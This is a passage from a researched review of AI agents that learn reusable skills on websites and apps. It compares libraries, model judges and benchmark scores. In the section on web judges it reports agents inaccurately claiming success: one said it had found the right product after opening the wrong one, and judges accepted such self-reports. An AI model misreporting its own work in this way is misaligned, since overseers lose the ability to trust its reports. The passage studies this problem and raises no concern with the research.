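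Other methods have coped less well with faulty feedback. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, tested three methods for learning written skills, each with two models, on six benchmarks. In one condition, they attached some outcomes to the wrong attempt's record, as can happen when feedback arrives out of order. On average, the agents improved only a little over a third as much as they had with correct feedback. The researchers counted the mismatches on spreadsheet tasks and found that they affected only 15% to 21% of the records.

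The damage was uneven, and one of the methods lost nothing on those spreadsheet tasks. A wrong pairing isn't quite the same as a wrong verdict, because both attempts may have succeeded and because the agent receives misleading details as well as a misleading result. In a related test, using a stronger model, GPT-5.5, reduced the largest loss from 15.8 percentage points to 6.3, but Yu and colleagues found that the model still did worse with every kind of faulty experience they tried.

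Agents can also keep testing skills after storing them. The agent in *FlowEvo* (Ren, Yue and colleagues, 2026) periodically compares tasks where it used a skill with similar tasks where it didn't, and stops using skills that repeatedly make things worse. Voyager's loop had no such step.

Maintenance can keep even a very poor library useful if a program can detect the faults. *SkillOps* (2026) tested libraries that grew from 200 to 2,000 skills while the proportion of degraded ones rose from 15% to 90%. One agent removed degraded skills and checked whether each skill's inputs and outputs fitted the next step. With the largest library, it still completed 80.5% of its tasks, over 31 percentage points more than the next-best method. But the degraded skills included duplicates and skills with mismatched data types, which software can detect without any information about a skill's purpose. Such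 checks would miss a fault like the one in the hotel expense claim.

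## How do skill-learning agents perform outside games?

Outside games, agents usually do better with a skill library. In tests on websites and everyday apps, a library typically raised an agent's score by 5 to 20 percentage points, though agents still failed many tasks. Most of these agents use a model judge to decide what to learn from, and about a third of the web attempts that such judges accept are failures. Better feedback added little to what an agent learned in some experiments, but in one the agent learned almost nothing without it.

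### Five agents and their libraries

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent, AWM, that writes down routines that worked on a website and reads them before later tasks. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the written routines with programs, a method called agent skill induction (ASI). (Zora Zhiruo Wang led both projects, and Guanzhi Wang led Voyager.) The agent in *SkillWeaver* also stores programs, but it practises on tasks it sets itself. The agent in *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) records lessons from failures as well as successes. ACE, described in *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), keeps a long list of written advice.

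The scores for the first four come from WebArena, which has working copies of shops, forums and other sites. ACE's score comes from AppWorld, which has simulated apps.

| Agent and model | What it stores | Actions supplied | What decides whether to store it | Without library | With library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM, GPT-4 | Written routines | Clicking, typing and similar | A model judge accepts the attempt | 15.0% | 35.5% |
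| ASI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Python functions | Clicking, typing and similar | A model judge accepts the attempt and a second run that uses the function | 32.7% | 40.4% |
| SkillWeaver, GPT-4o | Python functions | Browser commands for clicking, typing and similar | A model judge accepts the practice attempt, and test runs follow | 22.6% | 29.8% |
| ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Written advice | Clicking, typing and similar | It stores lessons from every attempt, and a model judge labels each attempt a success or failure | 40.5% | 48.8% |
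| ACE, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written advice and code | The apps' own functions | A model reviews the attempt, with or without the correct answers | 42.4% | 59.4% with answers, 57.2% without |

The rows can't be used to rank the agents because they use different models, Ouyang and colleagues left out the map tasks, and ACE's score averages four measures of completed work.

None of the four web agents had ready-made actions like Voyager's mineBlock, so they had to work out which clicks make up a search or an order. Their software did give them a precise view of each page through the accessibility tree, a text outline of links, buttons and fields that screen readers also use. Each item has a number, so an agent can press button 478 with the command click(478) instead of aiming a mouse. The agents had no exact success check to learn from. WebArena has a coded check for each task, but they couldn't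 use it.

### Written routines on the web

After an AWM agent attempts a task, a model judges whether it succeeded. If so, GPT-4 turns the parts that other tasks might need into a routine, replacing specific details with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". The software adds the routine to the prompt for later tasks. Some routines build on earlier ones. For example, the agent learned to find a place on a map by its name, then extended this routine to look up the place's zip code. Most of the improvement on map tasks came within about the first 40 tasks.

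Wang, Mao and colleagues report that AWM achieved a relative improvement of 51.1% over an earlier agent, which scored 23.5%. The earlier agent received each page's code as well as its outline. When they gave it only the outline, as AWM had, it scored 15.0%. That figure looks too low, because the same agent scored between 14.8% and 25.5% on the five individual sites.

A smaller test is more convincing. Many WebArena tasks share a template, so an agent can benefit from having just done a nearly identical one. The researchers therefore chose one task from each template, 197 in all. AWM completed 33.2% of them, compared with 20.5% for the agent without a library.

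Other studies later ran AWM with newer models and found much smaller gains:

| Model | Without library | With AWM | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 35.5% | +20.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.7% | 36.3% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | +0.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | −0.9 |

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues reported the Claude 3.5 Sonnet result, and Ouyang and colleagues reported the last three. Newer models probably already know how to search a shop or filter a list, much as GPT-4 knew that a furnace smelts iron, so a written routine adds less. This isn't certain, because the software around the models also changed. Even the newest of these models is now well behind the best, so the gain from 2024 is a poor guide to what such a library would add today.

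### Programs that must pass a second run

ASI tests its programs before storing them. In one example, the agent has to count the customer reviews that contain the word "satisfied". It finds two and answers "2". A model then writes two functions that cover most of the work, and the test runs like this:

```
original  = click("Marketing"), click("All Reviews"),
            type "satisfied", click("Search"), answer "2"
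rewritten = open_marketing_reviews(), search_reviews("satisfied"), answer "2"
test      = open_marketing_reviews(), search_reviews("satisfied")
run test, then let the agent finish the task
```

The test replay leaves out the final answer, "2". That answer was correct, so a full replay would pass even if both functions did nothing. Instead, the agent has to find the answer on the page that the functions opened. The software stores the functions if the judge accepts the new attempt, the attempt called at least one of them, and every call changed the page. Voyager had no such test, so its judge could have passed a mining program that mined nothing.

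ASI checks new skills more strictly than AWM does. Its programs passed the check on 15.6% of turns, while AWM added routines on 31.4%. With the same model, ASI scored 40.4% and AWM scored 36.3%. ASI also needed fewer steps per task (5.0 compared with 5.9) because one function call can replace several clicks.

Functions save more steps on long tasks. To change a customer's billing and shipping addresses, the ASI agent took 4 steps and the AWM agent took 27. An agent without a library ran out of its 50 steps before finishing.

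The second run requires a way to restore the starting state. *Lifting Traces to Logic* (2026) notes that such methods assume they can recreate the states from earlier attempts. That is rarely possible on a live website.

A stored program can also be too rigid. On a flight-booking site, typing "New York" brings up a list of nearby airports, and a function with a fixed series of steps can't choose from the list based on what appears. Functions may also fail on a different site. ASI learned a function that sorts products with a drop-down menu on WebArena's shop, but the real Target site uses a sidebar. The agent often detected such mismatches and rarely tried the functions affected. Its function for searching products still worked on Target's site.

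### Practice on self-proposed tasks

*SkillWeaver* is the closest of these systems to Voyager. GPT-4o looks at a website, proposes a short task that would teach it something new, and attempts it. A model judge reviews the actions, the screenshots and any changes to the site. If the judge accepts the attempt, GPT-4o turns the actions into a function. The software then runs the function, with inputs that GPT-4o makes up where necessary, and GPT-4o fixes any faults.

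The agent spent 160 rounds on each website, practising new skills and testing old ones. The researchers then gave it tasks written by people. Besides the gain on WebArena, its score on four live websites rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, or about nine more of the 57 tasks. People judged these results, so the gain doesn't depend on a faulty automated judge. But nine tasks is a small number, and the skill library didn't change the score on the car website.

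A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, improved from 9.2% to 14.1% on WebArena when it used the library of programs that GPT-4o had written. Voyager's library similarly helped a different agent, AutoGPT.

The researchers also compared the learned functions with official ones from the websites' documentation. The learned functions did about as well on the forum and the shop, which had fewer official functions, but worse on the code-hosting and map sites, where the official functions are more extensive. An agent that already has a good set of official functions may therefore gain little from writing its own.

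Even with a good function, the agent could fail if the model used it incorrectly. Asked for gluten-free chocolate chip cookies without nuts, the agent chose a suitable search function but entered "chocolate chip, -nuts" and found no recipes. It also needed more supervision than Voyager. In tests on live sites, its instructions prohibited it from creating accounts or contacting people, and the researchers checked every action before the agent carried it out.

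### How often web judges are right

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, collected 1,302 attempts by four models on five web benchmarks. Six experts on web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning and decided which attempts had succeeded. When a second expert reviewed some of the attempts, the two agreed on 89.3%, so even people don't always give the same verdict. The researchers then compared 12 model judges, and the benchmarks' own coded checks, with the experts:

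| Check | Accepted attempts that had succeeded (precision) | Successful attempts that it accepted (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' coded checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o with the researchers' simpler prompt | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o as the type of judge AWM used, with a screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.3, reading summaries of page changes | 52.5% | 82.4% |

None of the model judges reached 70% precision. If a library held programs accepted by a judge with 67.6% precision, and failures were independent, a task that needed five of them would have all five working only about one time in seven.

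The judges were less precise on harder tasks, as expected from the arithmetic for skill libraries. On WorkArena's basic ServiceNow tasks, 94.6% of the attempts that the best judge accepted had actually succeeded. On WorkArena++, which has longer tasks in the same software, the agents failed far more often and the figure was 63.0%.

Many false acceptances happened because the judge relied on the agent's own account. In one task, the agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened one in the first row but reported that it had found the right product, and the judge accepted the report. In another, the agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It only added the cereal to the cart, but the judge counted it as purchased.

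The coded checks made the opposite error, failing some attempts that had succeeded. An agent asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city could fail by answering in a full sentence, because the check accepted only "Acadia National Park". Experts judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had succeeded in 55.1% of its WebArena attempts, while the official checks passed 30.8%. The checks also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. Differences of only a few points in WebArena scores, including those for AWM with newer models, are therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

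The judges in this test used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Ouyang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged 72.7% of attempts on WebArena's shopping site. That figure includes correct rejections as well as correct acceptances, so it isn't directly comparable with precision.

### Experiments that change only the feedback

ASI and AWM differ in more than their checks, so their scores can't show what a better check is worth on its own. Other comparisons come closer:

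| Comparison | Change of interest | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| ACE with and without correct answers | Whether the reviewing model sees the answers | None |
| ReasoningBank with simulated judges | How many verdicts are right | None |
| Verified and unverified written skills on the shopping site | Whether the skill passed a second run | How the model wrote the skill |
| ASI and AWM | Whether the skill passed a second run | The form of the skills and the agent's actions |
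| SkillWeaver's functions and official ones | Who wrote the functions | What the functions can do |
| AWM with different models | The model | The surrounding software and some of the tasks |

In ACE, one model call attempts a task, another reviews the attempt and draws lessons, and a third turns the lessons into short entries. Each entry has counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for all three jobs and tested the agent on new tasks after it had learned from a training set.

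| Tasks | Without library | With correct answers in training | Without correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, jobs in everyday apps | 42.4% | 59.4% | 57.2% |
| FiNER, labelling financial reports | 70.7% | 78.3% | 71.1% |
| Formula, financial calculations | 67.5% | 85.5% | 83.0% |

On AppWorld, the correct answers added only about two points. The agent works by writing code, and a wrong call to an app usually produces an error message. The message doesn't show whether the agent finished the job, but it is enough for the agent to learn how the app's functions work, and what it learns is still correct even if the attempt failed.

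In FiNER, the model must assign one of 139 labels to each item in a financial report. A wrong label triggers no error message and looks much like a right one. Without the answers, almost all of the gain disappeared. When the agent had to learn during the test, without a training set or answers, it scored 67.3%, lower than its score with no library.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of learning depends critically on the quality of feedback. Their Formula results don't fully support this, because the agent kept most of its gain without the answers. When it learned during the test, it did slightly better without them (78.5%) than with them (76.5%). Perhaps a model can often spot a bad calculation by redoing it, but can't check a choice between similar labels that way. Learning without an outside check is clearly risky, but the harm depends on how well the model can find its own mistakes.

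A library can also lose good entries even when every success check is correct. Zhang and colleagues saw this in an earlier method, in which a model rewrites all its notes after each task. In one step, the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122, and the model's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no notes. Their method, ACE, avoids this by adding and editing individual entries.

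In the ReasoningBank paper, Ouyang and colleagues replaced their model judge's verdicts with the correct ones, then reversed a share at random to test accuracies from 100% down to 50%, which is chance level. Perfect verdicts gave the best result, but results varied little between 70% and 90% accuracy.

Because these errors were random, the test alone could give too favourable a picture. But in the main results, which used the real judge, the agent's score on the shopping site rose from 39.0% to 49.7%, even though the judge was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

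The form of the library probably explains much of this tolerance. ReasoningBank stores general advice, such as checking that a search has returned everything before answering. If the judge mistakes a failure for a success, the advice may still be sensible, and the model can ignore it if it doesn't fit. A faulty program is more dangerous than faulty advice because the agent runs it without reconsidering each step. Learning from failed attempts as well as successful ones raised ReasoningBank's score on the site from 46.5% to 49.7%, but lowered AWM's from 44.4% to 42.2%.

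**Verified skills.** Wang, Gandhi and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the second run from the effect of storing programs. They tested four versions of their agent on the shopping site:

| What the agent received | Second run? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Written routines to read | no | 32.6% |
| Programs to read | yes | 36.4% |
| The programs rewritten as text | yes | 39.0% |
| Programs it could call | yes | 40.1% |

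Verified text scored 6.4 points higher than unverified text, and being able to call the programs added only another 1.1. This suggests that the quality of the skills mattered more than the ability to run them. But the 32.6% given for unverified text is identical to the main results' score for the agent without a library. The main results give 34.8% for the agent with written routines. If 34.8% is right, verification added 4.2 points, not 6.4.

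Part of the gain may also come from clearer writing. The unverified routines often combined two tasks, such as finding a product and adding it to a wish list, whereas the program only searched for the product. A model that has to write a function with a name and inputs may divide the work more sensibly, even if nobody tests the result.

### Skills that people write

People write much better skills than models do, at least in *SkillsBench* (2026), the main test of the difference. A "skill" in this benchmark is a set of written instructions that an agent receives with a task. The tasks come from fields such as healthcare, cybersecurity and office work, and code scores each result. The benchmark compares the same agent with and without the instructions.

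*SoK* reports that human-prepared skills raised the average success rate from 24.3% to 40.6% on an early version of the benchmark with 86 tasks. Skills that the models wrote for themselves lowered it slightly. On a newer version with 87 tasks, human-prepared skills added an average of 16.6 percentage points across 18 combinations of model and agent software, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 points.

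The two averages are close, but they come from different versions of the test and aren't directly comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared the newer version with an 86-task one and found only 79 tasks in common, some of which had changed. The loss from self-written skills was measured on the early version.

Even good instructions can make an agent perform worse. In the early version, agents did worse on 16 of 84 tasks when given human-prepared skills, in one case by 39.3 points. This happened where the model already did well and the instructions conflicted with its own approach.

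Comparing skills prepared by people with skills written by a model doesn't isolate the value of a success check. The tasks and final scoring stay the same, but people may know things about a task that the model doesn't, and they may test their instructions more carefully. The human-prepared skills are also closer to Voyager's ready-made primitives than to the library it builds itself. They show how much good instructions can help an agent, but a model that learns from its own attempts may never write any as good.

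*MIND-Skill* (2026) suggests that useful instructions are hard to write because they won't fit the next task if they keep too many details of the last one, but they repeat what the model could have worked out for itself if they are too general. Useful instructions fall between these extremes and record facts that take experience to discover, such as that an app returns results a page at a time and the agent must keep requesting pages until one comes back empty. Some researchers try to strike this balance by having agents write skills from smaller pieces of work. The agent in *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026), for example, can write a skill after each step of a plan instead of after the whole task.

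Researchers disagree about how long the instructions should be. *SkillsBench* found that short procedures worked better than exhaustive documentation, while Zhang and colleagues argue that models do best with long, detailed notes. The difference may come from the tasks. AppWorld has many functions, each with peculiarities worth noting. Zhang and colleagues accept that a single rule may be enough for a puzzle like the Game of 24.

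### An exact check and little reuse

A proof assistant accepts only valid proofs, so a library of proven results should contain no broken entries. LEGO-Prover builds such a library from lemmas, small results that can help prove larger ones. TroVE, a related system, stores functions for solving mathematical problems.

*Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) found that neither of these two systems directly reused the tools it had learned. A model might still benefit indirectly by reading a stored lemma and writing its own version, but further tests suggested that this couldn't explain all of the reported gains.

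A valid entry may be too specific to reuse. For example, few other problems will need a lemma that x must be 4 whenever 3x + 5 = 17. Web agents have less trouble with this because the same few jobs, like searching and filtering, come up repeatedly on a site, as fetching wood does in Minecraft.

The original studies missed the lack of reuse because they mainly compared how many problems the system solved with and without its library. The versions without a library also lacked other parts, any of which could have produced the gain. *Library Learning Doesn't* recommends removing as little as possible at a time and checking how the system uses its library. Few studies of web agents do this. When Wang, Mao and colleagues let GPT-4 call its routines as functions on Mind2Web, another web benchmark, it called them in only 18.5% of tasks.

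Extra computing is another possible explanation. Building a library takes many extra calls to the model, and an agent might do as well by spending those calls on more attempts. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) examined LEGO-Prover more closely in *LLM Library Learning Fails* and argued that the system without a library should get the same amount of computing as the one with a library.

The ReasoningBank results are some evidence against that explanation. On the shopping site, Ouyang and colleagues let the agent without a library make five attempts at each task and pick the best, which raised its score from 39.0% to 42.2%. The agent with a library scored 49.7% in a single attempt.
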